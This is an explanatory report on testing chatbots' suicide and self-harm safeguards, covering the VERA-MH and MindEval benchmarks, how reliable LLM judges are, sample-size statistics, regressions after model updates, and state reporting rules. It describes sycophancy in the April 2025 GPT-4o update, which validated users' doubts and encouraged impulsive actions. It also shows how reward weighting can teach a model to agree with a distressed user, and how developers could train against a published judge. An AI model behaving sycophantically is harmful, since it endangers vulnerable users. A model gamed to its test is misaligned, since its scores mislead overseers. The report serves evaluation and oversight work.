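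Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The transcripts are private for good reason, so outsiders can't recheck them.

### What counts as a pass

VERA-MH grades whether a chatbot detects a possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, converses supportively, and stays within the limits of an AI. For each of these five dimensions, the judge works through mostly yes-or-no questions about faults, starting with the most serious. At the first fault, the judge rates the chatbot either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" on that dimension and moves on to the next. The judge gives a rating of "best practice" only if it finds no faults.

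Narrow questions make the grades more consistent and show a developer exactly what went wrong, but stopping at the first fault hides any others in the same dimension. In half of the 90 conversations in the validation study, GPT-4o as judge found that the chatbot had failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It found a failure to provide a valid round-the-clock crisis service in only 11 (12%). A New York inspector would want the second figure, which may be too low because the judge skipped that question if it had already found another fault. Belli and colleagues note that the judge could go through every question, and an operator that uses VERA-MH as legal evidence should set it up that way.

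The next choice is how to combine the ratings. Suppose 100 conversations get five ratings each, and 20 of the conversations have one harmful rating. Then 96% of the ratings are acceptable, but only 80% of the conversations have no harmful rating. Belli and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing a table of 20 percentages for each chatbot, which is informative but makes chatbots hard to compare. Spring Health gave its own product a single score of 82 out of 100, but Mathew doesn't explain in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* how the ratings were combined. In an average, a warm tone can make up for a missing crisis line. The statutes don't allow that, so the required referral needs its own pass mark.

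MindEval instead scores models from 1 to 6 on five broad qualities, such as clinical competence and the therapeutic relationship. The best of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 3.83. These scores are useful to a company that wants to build a better counselor, but they are not evidence about crisis referrals, because Pombal and colleagues left out imminent self-harm. They did so because the models in early experiments had either responded safely every time or refused to continue, so the scores hardly varied.

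### Who grades

An LLM judge can grade thousands of conversations overnight, but its grades have to be checked against clinicians' grades. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. Experts from ten governments developed this guidance mainly for capability tests. The guidance also warns that automation pushes designers towards whatever a machine can score easily, which in this field is whether the chatbot gives a phone number.

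For VERA-MH, six clinicians graded the 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading, and three clinicians graded each conversation. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, and the GPT-4o judge's agreement with their majority was 0.81 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.87). A majority vote is easier to agree with because it cancels out some individual errors, so the higher figure doesn't make the judge better than a clinician. With the judge added to the clinicians as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, so the judge graded about as well as another trained clinician.

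The four models tested as judges did less well on the worst replies, identifying between 77% and 85% of the replies that most of the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

Such errors matter more as chatbots improve. Compared with individual clinicians, GPT-4o missed roughly a fifth of the harmful ratings and wrongly gave a harmful rating in about 6% of the acceptable cases. Suppose a very good chatbot deserves a harmful rating only 1% of the time. The judge would report

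0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.06 ≈ 6.7%,

and about seven in eight of those failures would be false alarms. Some of the 6% will be the clinicians' own mistakes, so the true error is probably smaller. Even so, a judge of this quality can't confirm a 99% pass rate by itself. Clinicians would have to read every conversation it fails and a random sample of those it passes.

Spring Health employed all ten people who wrote the validation study, and all ten held equity in the company. The six clinicians were also employees. They had trained together on the rubric, and the study acknowledges that this may have raised their agreement. The company also has an interest in the test's success. Its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) encourages employers and policymakers to require the test. However, the conversations and ratings are public, so a university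 could hire its own clinicians and repeat the grading.

Some developers report plain percentage agreement instead, which can mislead. If clinicians and a judge each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. An observed agreement of 88% is then only a third of the way from chance to perfect:

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows the same gap in real data. Its judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of counseling dialogues, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39.

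MindEval's judge also agreed with human experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but these experts were less consistent than VERA-MH's. When two chatbots had talked to the same patient, pairs of psychologists agreed on which was better 53% to 76% of the time, and the judge agreed with the psychologists 56% to 77% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. MindEval's broad scores depend more on personal judgment than VERA-MH's narrow questions do.

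Model judges may also favor models from their own family. When GPT-5 graded MindEval, its own ranking rose by an average of 1.58 places, although Gemini ranked itself slightly lower. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that one judge favored its own model family by almost a full point, and argues against averaging a panel's scores when one member is an outlier on safety. It also notes that in a study of replies to users with psychosis, a panel's agreement with clinicians (0.74) was no better than its best member's (0.75). It is safer to pick a judge from a different family than the model being tested and to report each judge's results separately.

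A judge also needs checking in every language it will grade in. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judges across six languages and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced harms.

### 59 runs, or 299

If a chatbot's true pass rate were 95%, it would pass 59 independent runs in a row with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So after 59 runs without a failure, a tester can say at 95% confidence that the pass rate exceeds 95%. For a pass rate *p*, the number of clean runs needed is

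*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*,

which gives 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. A test can allow some failures if it is larger.

| Failures allowed | Runs to show more than 95% | Runs to show more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the row before testing begins. If a chatbot passes exactly 95% of the time and its operator keeps repeating failed batches of 59 tests, the operator has an even chance of getting a batch with no failures within 14 attempts.

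A test also needs a rule for runs that produce no result. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counted 57 of its 3,300 phone calls as failures because they couldn't be graded. Leaving them out would have raised the agents' scores. The same rule suits a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, because a chatbot that doesn't answer such a person has failed.

These calculations depend most on the runs being independent. If all 299 runs use one scenario in which the user plainly states a wish to die, they give little evidence of how the chatbot treats a user who only hints at it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own items from accuracy on the wider set of similar items. The law applies to the wider set, and rerunning the same items can't show how well they represent it.

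Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If a tester runs each scenario *m* times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten scenarios, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19. According to *evalci* (2026), which cites earlier work by Miller, the correct margin of error can be more than three times the one usually reported.

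VERA-MH's recommended set has 60 conversations with high-risk personas, two for each of 30 personas. If the conversations were independent, 59 passes with no failures would be enough to support a pass rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. But if the second conversation with each persona always turned out like the first, a perfect result would support a pass rate of only about 90%. Testers usually learn more about a chatbot by writing a new scenario than by rerunning an old one.

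Repeated runs are still useful because a stable average can hide inconsistent behavior, which affects the users who get a bad run. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), the overall pass rate never changed by more than 4.7 points between repeats of the same test, but results on individual tasks matched only 74% to 92% of the time.

### Who is missing from the average

Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users write in English and 5% in Spanish, and it passes 99% of the English conversations and 60% of the Spanish ones. Its average, weighted by users, is 97%. An operator could honestly publish that figure even though 40% of at-risk Spanish speakers got no referral.

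The simulated users may also hide the problem. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were the least reliable substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. VERA-MH is only in English, and its personas mainly reflect Americans. Its developers understandably left race out to keep the model from playing stereotypes, but this means the test can't show whether race makes a difference.

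VERA-MH also covers only adults. Wood's *Advancing Safer AI Standards for Children and Mental Health*, written for Spring Health, says that tests for young people will need their own research and clinical input. Until those tests exist, a VERA-MH result provides little evidence about how a chatbot treats young people, the users these laws protect most strictly.

Each group needs its own sample. Showing a pass rate above 95% for adults and minors in each of three languages takes six sets of 59 different scenarios, or 354 in all. People who aren't at risk also need their own sample. VERA-MH has ten such personas, which yield 20 conversations. Even if the chatbot raised no false alarms in those conversations, its false alarm rate could still be 14%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases in ordinary traffic.

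### Should the scenarios be secret?

Spring Health's product first scored 76 on VERA-MH. According to Mathew, the results showed that the product could do more for users in the seconds before a human clinician took over, so the company changed its protocols and the score rose to 82. Tests are meant to lead to such improvements, but Spring Health had helped write this one, and outsiders can't tell from the second score how much of the gain would appear with users unlike the 100 personas.

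VERA-MH, like MindEval, generates new conversations each time, so nobody can memorize them. But its personas and rubric stay the same, so a developer could run the personas thousands of times during training and use the published judge as the reward. The chatbot would then learn to score well with that judge. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and add that without an independent body to verify how a company ran the test, the company could also pick its best result.

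Secret scenarios prevent most of this. NIST (2026) launched a program in July that tests volunteers' AI models on data they haven't seen, although the first three tasks concern image analysis. Scenarios are harder to keep secret with a live chatbot, because the operator's servers receive every message the tester sends. Each scenario is secret only until its first use, so the tester has to keep writing new ones.

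Public tests have advantages. An operator can learn what it has to do before a regulator penalizes it, and a start-up can check its app without paying for access. Clinicians can object to a bad criterion, which matters when experts disagree about what makes a reply good. If a test is entirely secret, a mistaken rubric could fail good chatbots for years without outsiders noticing.

A test can be partly public and partly secret. The tester publishes the rubric, the judge's instructions and a practice set, but keeps secret the scenarios that determine the result. After each round, it replaces those scenarios and publishes the old ones so that outsiders can check whether they were fair. The tester can also compare scores on the practice and secret scenarios. If a chatbot passes 97% of the practice scenarios and 85% of secret ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably tuned it to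 the practice set.

### Reading a claimed pass rate

A reader who comes across a figure such as "99% safe" can ask:

- Did the testers use the product as its users see it, or only the model?
- Who played the user, and did the indirect disclosures stay indirect?
- Does a pass mean that the required referral appeared, or is it an average of several qualities?
- What share of the failures that clinicians found did the judge also catch?
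- How many different scenarios were there, and in how many was the user at risk?
- What happened to the runs that crashed or ended in a refusal?
- What was the result for the worst-served group, and how often did users who were not at risk get a referral?
- Could the developer have trained on the scenarios, and how many attempts came before the published one?
- Who ran the test, and what do they sell?

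## How can a safeguard be kept from getting worse after an update?

A test result applies only to the version tested, and that version may soon be replaced. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of putting it into ChatGPT. An update can make an operator's suicide safeguard perform worse, which engineers call a regression, even if the text of the operator's protocol stays the same. The operator would still "maintain" that protocol under California's law.

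| What changes | Statement in the protocol that stays true | How the safeguard can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The chatbot refers users at risk to a crisis service | The new version stops asking about suicidal thoughts, or drops the subject after one refusal |
| System prompt | The prompt contains crisis instructions | A new line asking for short, upbeat replies competes with them |
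| Classifier threshold | A classifier screens every message | Someone raises the threshold after complaints about false alarms |
| Memory feature | The chatbot responds to what the user expresses | A stored preference for "no hotlines" follows the user into a crisis |
| Supplier retires a version | The operator tested the model before launch | The replacement has never been through the operator's tests |

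Retraining a classifier can change which messages are flagged even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the old classifier scored a typical message expressing a passive wish to be dead at 0.75, and the retrained one scores it at 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the operator stops flagging such messages, although the new classifier may rank messages by risk just as well as the old one.

A start-up that licenses its model can usually request a fixed, dated version, which protects it until the supplier retires that version. If its software requests the newest version instead, the model can change suddenly.

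### How training for one goal weakens another

The same weights produce everything a model writes, so training that adjusts them for one purpose can also change how the model behaves in other situations. If a new round of training contains no conversations with people at risk, nothing in it penalizes the model for handling those conversations worse. Developers can reduce this danger by including crisis conversations from earlier training in each new round.

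Conflicting rewards are harder to deal with. In reinforcement learning, a developer typically adds up scores for several goals:

reward = Σ *wₖrₖ*,

where *rₖ* is the score for one goal and *wₖ* is its weight. Take an invented case in which a user writes that their friends only pretend to like them. One possible reply agrees that the friends sound fake. Another gently doubts it and asks how the user has been lately. The main score, which has a weight of 1, gives the agreeing reply 0.4 and the questioning reply 0.6. Users' own ratings give them 0.9 and 0.5. If the ratings have weight *w*, the agreeing reply earns more when

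0.4 + 0.9*w* > 0.6 + 0.5*w*,

which means when *w* is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.3 the model still learns to ask. If a second team adds another signal with the same preferences and the same weight, the total reaches 0.6 and the model learns to agree. Each team could have tested its own change and found nothing wrong.

### April 2025

Something like this happened to ChatGPT when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

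The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

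OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. But some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have shown whether their concern was justified. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and decided to release the update.

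OpenAI's review included questions about suicide, but the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than lonely people who want agreement. A model can answer a direct question about suicide very well and still agree with a lonely person that nobody cares about them. A steady score on explicit disclosures is therefore poor evidence that an update hasn't affected the rest of the safeguard.

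By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) quoted that post on his blog and found it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May.

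In that second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. All of this, including the explanation of the cause, comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers makes the account more believable, since it could have left that out.

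Claude Fable 5 regressed in how it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm, which is the behavior the chatbot laws are about. Anthropic made most of its fix in the Claude.ai system prompt, so a companion app that moved to Fable 5 through the API would have got the regression without most of the fix.

### Before the release

Suppose a companion app has a million weekly users and its supplier is about to retire the model it runs on. The operator first has to record the exact model version, system prompt, classifier, classifier threshold, and memory settings now in use. All of these together determine what users get, so the operator should give the combination a release number and treat a change to any part as a new release.

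The operator then runs a fixed set of test conversations on the old release and the new one. The set should cover explicit and indirect disclosures, refusals of help, long conversations, and harmless talk that should not trigger a referral. The operator can add a case after every real failure but should keep the original cases so scores stay comparable over the years. If a language model grades the replies, its version must stay fixed too. Otherwise, a stricter grader can make an unchanged chatbot look worse, or a more lenient one can hide a decline. When the supplier also retires the grading model, the operator can have the new grader regrade saved transcripts from the old release.

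Before anyone sees the scores, the operator needs to decide what result would stop the release. After April 2025, it should also have clinicians talk freely with the new version, and give someone who isn't responsible for the launch date the power to block the release on the clinicians' advice. A clinician's impression that replies have become too agreeable may be wrong, but it is a good reason to write twenty new test conversations to check it.

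### Is 91% worse than 95%?

Suppose the old release gives a proper referral in 95% of test conversations and the new one in 91%. Whether this is a real decline or luck depends on the number of runs. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*p₁* − *p₂*) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two pass rates, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of runs per version. With 200 runs each,

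*z* = 0.04 / √(2 × 0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 1.6.

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about one time in 20 when the versions are equally good. So an operator with 200 runs per version would probably approve the worse version.

| Runs per version | *z* for a fall from 95% to 91% | Chance of detecting such a fall |
|---|---|---|
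| 200 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 640 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 94% |

These figures assume independent runs. Small tests can also exaggerate a decline. The drop from 100% to 94% between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 amounts to three failures if each score came from about 50 conversations. If the two models were equally good, all three failures would fall on the newer one by chance about one time in eight.

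Testing both versions on the same scenarios makes real differences between them easier to detect. For example, the old version might fail 10 of 200 scenarios and the new one 18. If the new version fails the same 10 plus eight more, all eight changes are for the worse, and two equally good versions would produce eight changes in the same direction less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the new version broke 18 scenarios and fixed 10, which could easily be chance, but the operator should still read the 18 new failures.

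A test can miss a decline in a safeguard. If both versions pass 190 of 200 runs, the new one could still be about four points worse, at 95% confidence. A stricter rule would block the release unless the test rules out a drop of more than, say, two points. With a one-sided 5% test, an equally good version needs about 1,500 runs to have an 80% chance of meeting that rule. This is affordable when one language model plays the user and another grades the replies, but much less so when clinicians have to grade every reply.

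Small losses also add up. If each of five updates lowers the pass rate by one point, it falls from 95% to 90%. With 1,000 runs per version, each comparison with the previous release gives a *z* of about 1 or less, and the operator will usually approve the update. Comparing the fifth update with the original release gives a *z* of 4.2. An operator should therefore test every new release against a fixed reference version as well as the previous one, and keep the reference version's results after the supplier retires it.

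### One percent of the users

The new release then goes to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, which in this example is 10,000 people. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 15 of them will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If the referral rate fell from 95% to 91%, the expected number who miss a referral would rise by 0.6, which no statistical test could detect. To get 640 people showing these signs on each version within a week, the operator would need about 427,000 users on each, or about 85% of its users in total.

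A small trial can still find broken software, such as a crisis card that doesn't load on older phones, and can reveal a large shift in detection. With the detector assumed earlier (90% sensitivity and 99% specificity), 10,000 users would produce about 113 flags in a week. If the count drops to 60, something has changed. But most flags are false alarms, so the drop could mean the detector has improved. Reviewers have to read the flagged conversations and a sample of the unflagged ones to find out.

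User ratings are the wrong measure of whether an update has weakened a safeguard. In OpenAI's A/B test, people liked the sycophantic version, and someone in distress may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with their worst thoughts. A trial of a few days also can't show how a relationship with a chatbot develops over months. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

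### Going back

As the release rolls out to all users, the operator keeps sending test disclosures through the live system and monitoring the flags. It should have written conditions for a rollback, such as two explicit test disclosures in one day that get no referral, or an unexplained one-third drop in flags. The engineer on duty should be able to roll back the release under these conditions without a meeting.

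An operator can roll back an update only while the old model is still available, so it should switch models several weeks before its supplier retires the old one. Rolling back doesn't remove the faulty version's replies from ongoing conversations, and the restored model may continue in their tone. Notes that the faulty version saved to memory also remain. The operator may have to delete these notes or add instructions to the affected conversations.

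Emergency repairs are updates too, and adding a line to the system prompt to fix one behavior can weaken another. The operator therefore needs a short version of its test set that runs in minutes, and needs to run the full set the next day.

The last part of the procedure is a change log. For each release, it records the date, what changed and why, both versions' results, who approved the release, and any objections and the responses to them. If a tester reported that the model felt off, the log should show who decided to release it anyway. If a user is harmed months later, the log is also the only practical way to determine which version they were talking to.

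### What Colorado would ask for

Colorado's act lets the attorney general ask operators for metrics on the "efficacy and reliability" of their safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's page on the rules. Rule 13.3 of the Colorado Department of Law's August draft would use this power to require operators to describe in their annual reports how they evaluate whether their suicide and self-harm protocols continue to perform reliably over time and "following changes to the service". Operators would also have to report the metrics they use and their values over time. This reporting would be mandatory, unlike much of what the draft suggests about detection methods.

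Rule 13.3 only requires operators to report, however, so an operator that found its detector had got worse after an update, and described this accurately, would have complied. Rule 11 has similar wording, but under its factors for protecting minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, a safeguard that weakens after a model update counts against the operator. The draft has no such factor for the suicide and self-harm protocol, which is odd, since a weakened safeguard could do the most harm there.

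The rule numbers come from the August text. The citations in Crenshaw's letter show that the October interim draft renumbered the consumer-rights rules from 7 to 8, so the chatbot rules' numbers have probably changed too. Readers of a later version can search for the rules by wording instead of number.

An annual figure can hide a regression. If referrals work 95% of the time for 50 weeks and 60% of the time for two, the average for the year is still about 94%. "Values over time" could mean one value a year or one for each release, and only per-release values would reveal the two-week drop. The draft's timetable would also let an operator wait until July 2029 to report a regression from January 2028.

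The Chamber of Commerce wants the department to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors, and to give businesses notice and a chance to fix them. That would benefit operators that roll back a bad update within days, but also those that never compare versions, because they wouldn't know of a failure to correct until somebody complained.

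### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical software have dealt with updates for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and a significant change to a device can require a new application. For software that uses AI, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

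The operator of a companion app could write a similar plan. It might cover moves to newer versions of the same supplier's model, require 1,500 test conversations per version, and block any release that may have lowered the referral rate by more than two percentage points. The main advantage is that the operator commits to a standard before it is under pressure to meet a launch date.

The comparison with medical devices fails in two ways. The FDA's arrangement works because a maker with a plan avoids repeated applications. None of the state laws on companion chatbots requires approval before launch, so no regulator would review an operator's plan, and the operator would gain nothing by having one. A medical device also has a stated purpose, such as finding tumors in scans, so its maker can describe a planned change and measure how well the device still serves that purpose. People use a chatbot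 for almost anything, and new weights can change how it behaves in all of those uses at once.

A device maker plans its own changes, but a start-up that licenses a model often can't know what its supplier will change next. Its plan can specify only the tests that a new version must pass, and what the app will do if that version fails and the old one is no longer available. Whether the start-up is liable for a regression that its supplier caused is a separate legal question. To protect users, the plan needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the new model, such as fixed crisis messages triggered by a classifier that the start-up controls, or turning off the companion feature until a version passes.

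## What can regulators and outside auditors check?

An operator can test every release and keep a careful change log without showing either to anyone outside the company. California's SB 243 will begin to change this in July 2027, when operators of companion chatbots must start sending an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation, and for preventing chatbot responses about it. The report may include only these items, and the office must post the data on its website.

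### Ten thousand referrals

Suppose two apps each have 5 million conversations a year, 10,000 of which involve real risk. Each app gives at most one referral per conversation and reports to California that it gave 10,000 referrals.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals reported | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referrals to people at risk | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Referrals to people not at risk | 1,000 | 7,000 |
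| Conversations with real risk and no referral | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Precision | 90% | 30% |

A has a very good detector and B has a poor one, but both report the same number to the state. B's description of its protocol might show that it relies on a list of phrases, which would be a useful warning, but B doesn't have to include an error rate. A change from one year to the next is just as hard to interpret. If B reports 15,000 referrals the following year, it may have more users, more users in distress, a better detector, or more false alarms.

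The count also depends on what an operator treats as one referral. If a banner and the model's reply both give the 988 number in the same turn, one operator may count one referral and another may count two. Similarly, a user who sees the number on ten evenings may be counted as one referral or ten.

In *Comments for the Record on Colorado’s Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), the trade association NetChoice called raw referral counts unreliable and warned that they reward over-referral and tuning of the threshold. It has a good case, because an operator can make its count look better without improving its detector. It can lower the threshold if the public takes a high count as a sign of diligence, or raise it if the public takes a high count as a sign of a dangerous product.

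Oregon's and Washington's laws also provide for public reporting. Washington operators must publish their protocols and the previous year's number of crisis referrals, but that number has the same defect as California's.

### The audits that SB 243 lost

An earlier version of California's bill would have required more of operators. Bennett's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the 3 July 2025 version. Operators would have had to submit their platforms to regular audits by an independent third party and publish a high-level summary of the findings. They would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions.

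TechNet and other trade organizations objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. Amendments of 4 September then replaced the audits with self-reporting and the two earlier counts with the referral count, according to Bennett's second *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support, partly because of the loss of the audits and the wait until July 2027 for any reports. The wording of the protocol requirement also changed. In Bennett's July summary, an operator must have "implemented" a protocol before its chatbot may engage with users, while in the September summary it only "maintains" one.

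The two abandoned counts weren't much better than the one that replaced them. Under the first, A and B would each have reported 10,000 detections, though a regulator could at least have compared detections with referrals and asked about any gap. The second, which counted how often a chatbot brought up suicide, might have done harm because it could have included cases where the chatbot asked a distressed user directly about suicide, as it should.

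The audits were the most important thing lost. They would have been hard to conduct, since the bill set no minimum for detection and an auditor would have had to decide whether B's 7,000 misses broke the law. But an auditor would at least have had a reason to look for those misses. The state's public health department told legislators it could collect and publish the reports with its existing staff. Those staff could plausibly post figures on a website, but checking the figures would take people with other skills.

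### Colorado's annual report

Colorado's draft would give the state much more information. The August text from the Colorado Department of Law would require operators to report the number of referrals, the number of conversations in the same period, and their "referral accuracy", which amounts to precision.

With these figures, Colorado could tell A from B. If *R* is the number of referrals, *a* the accuracy and *N* the number of conversations, the rate of correct referrals is

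*R* × *a* / *N*,

which is 180 per 100,000 conversations for A and 60 for B.

But an operator can raise its precision by referring fewer people. Suppose a third app, C, has the same traffic and the same 10,000 conversations with real risk, but refers users in only the 2,000 conversations with the most explicit messages. If 1,960 of those involve real risk, C's precision is 98%, higher than A's 90%, even though C has missed 8,040 conversations with real risk.

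The denominator gives a clue, because C makes only 39 correct referrals per 100,000 conversations. C could reply that its users are less troubled than A's. Sensitivity is the rate of correct referrals divided by *p*, the share of conversations with real risk:

sensitivity = (*R* × *a* / *N*) / *p*.

If *p* is 0.2%, as in the example, C catches about 20% of the people at risk, but if *p* were 0.04%, C would catch 98%. The report doesn't include *p*, and C may not know it. A regulator can still compare similar services and question the ones whose rates look unusually low.

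The draft would address the missing number indirectly, by requiring operators to describe, along with their reliability figures, how they identify, measure and address cases in which their protocols fail, including failures to detect someone who needed a response. But the department lets operators choose the measure. C could review its user complaints, find 12 misses and report 12. The draft doesn't require C to have anyone read a sample of unflagged conversations, and even an operator that does so will need a very large sample to estimate its protocol's sensitivity with much precision.

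The draft is far more exact about sexual content shown to minors. An operator must state how many outside reports it received and how many of them proved true, proved false or were still undecided. It must also count the cases it found itself and give the average and median time it took to resolve a report. The department could ask for the same figures on missed suicide disclosures. The cases counted would be a biased sample of the misses, but each confirmed case would have a record that an inspector could ask to see.

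Another weakness of referral accuracy is that each operator would calculate it in its own way, because the clinical tools the draft names weren't made for reading transcripts. If one company counts a passive wish to be dead as real risk and another doesn't, their figures will differ even if their chatbots behave identically.

The timetable also needs correcting, because the first report is due by 1 July 2027 but covers all of 2027. This is presumably a mistake, since later reports cover the preceding year.

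### Too much detail, or too little?

Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls the reporting requirements extensive and asks the department to fit them to each operator's size and capacity. The draft sorts operators into five tiers, from fewer than 500,000 monthly users to more than 10 million, but requires the same report from every tier. NetChoice also wanted the metrics scaled to the operator's size and type of service.

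Small operators may have too few referrals to measure their accuracy reliably. If a small app issued 40 referrals in a year and 30 were correct, its accuracy is 75%, give or take 13 points, so next year's figure could change a lot by chance. Regulators should still ask small operators for some evidence, because a companion app with 50,000 lonely users may be more dangerous to each of them than a general assistant with 50 million users. A small operator could instead run a fixed set of test conversations and report the results, since the size of that test doesn't depend on how many customers the company has.

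The draft also reduces the reporting burden. An operator may submit a report that it wrote for another state if the report is reasonably similar, with an appendix for whatever is missing. It may also submit existing internal documents with a guide to where the required information appears, so a company that keeps good records would have less to write.

In *On Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), EPIC, CFA and Fairplay complain that the public has to rely on AI companies' own numbers, which the companies may manipulate to make their chatbots look safer. The groups ask for figures that are as quantitative and consistent as possible, and for the state to publish them without personal information. They cite California's reports as an example of how to do this without identifying users, but they name the wrong agency as the recipient.

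Their proposal doesn't fully resolve their own complaint, because an annual report is also a company's own account of itself. A short verification clause in the draft does address the problem. The department could request documents, source materials, records or a demonstration "sufficient to verify any element of the submission", and the operator would have 30 days to comply. Crenshaw objects that this creates "ongoing audit exposure" and wants reasonable timelines for responding. The clause does create that exposure, but without it A's 90% would be an unverified, self-reported figure.

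Still, this power covers only what the operator has submitted. If C reports no estimate of its missed cases, the department has none to verify, though it could ask for the records behind C's account of how it looks for them. A demonstration shows how the chatbot behaves that day, and by then it may be two versions newer than the one in the report. The draft also doesn't specify who chooses the test conversations, and if the operator does, the chatbot will probably pass.

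The department could still change any of this in the final rules. Crenshaw welcomed several revisions in the October interim draft, such as a different test for when software materially influences a decision, but that test falls under the act on automated decisions and does not affect crisis referrals.

### Verification that companies can choose

On 9 September 2026, a year after California dropped outside checks from SB 243, its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent verification organizations. These are bodies outside an AI company that assess its systems. Verification is voluntary for companies, and the scheme is not due until 2028.

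Earlier versions of the bills suggest who might do this work. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organizations after considering each applicant's independence from the industry and plan for assessing AI risks. AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enroll with the state. The signed texts may set different conditions.

A voluntary scheme can't replace the audits in the July 2025 bill. A would probably apply because it expects to pass, but B and C have little reason to apply unless a business customer, an insurer or an app store requires verification. The scheme could still be useful if the organizations doing the verification publish their methods, because a regulator could then adopt one that works. Even a voluntary certificate has to specify whether the organization examined a language model or the finished app.

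In September, California also enacted child-safety requirements for operators of companion chatbots available to children. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists documented risk assessments, age assurance, a published child safety policy, restrictions on advertising and data use, and default settings that only a parent can change.

These duties differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can read a published policy. A tester can open a child's account and try to change the settings without a parent. An inspector needs access to the company's systems to check a restriction on data, because the chat window doesn't show where a child's messages go. A risk assessment is easy to obtain but hard to judge. If the operator rated the danger of missed disclosures as low, the inspector has to ask what evidence supported that rating.

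### Documents, test accounts and real conversations

An auditor can work with three levels of access. At the first, the operator hands over documents, such as the protocol, the classifier's settings, test results for each release, the change log and any objections from staff. These show what the operator decided and what it knew, and an auditor can check them for contradictions. If the protocol promises a full test before every release, and the log lists nine releases but there are only six sets of results, the operator has broken its own rule three times. An auditor can also compare the referral total in the annual report with the software's record of the banners it displayed.

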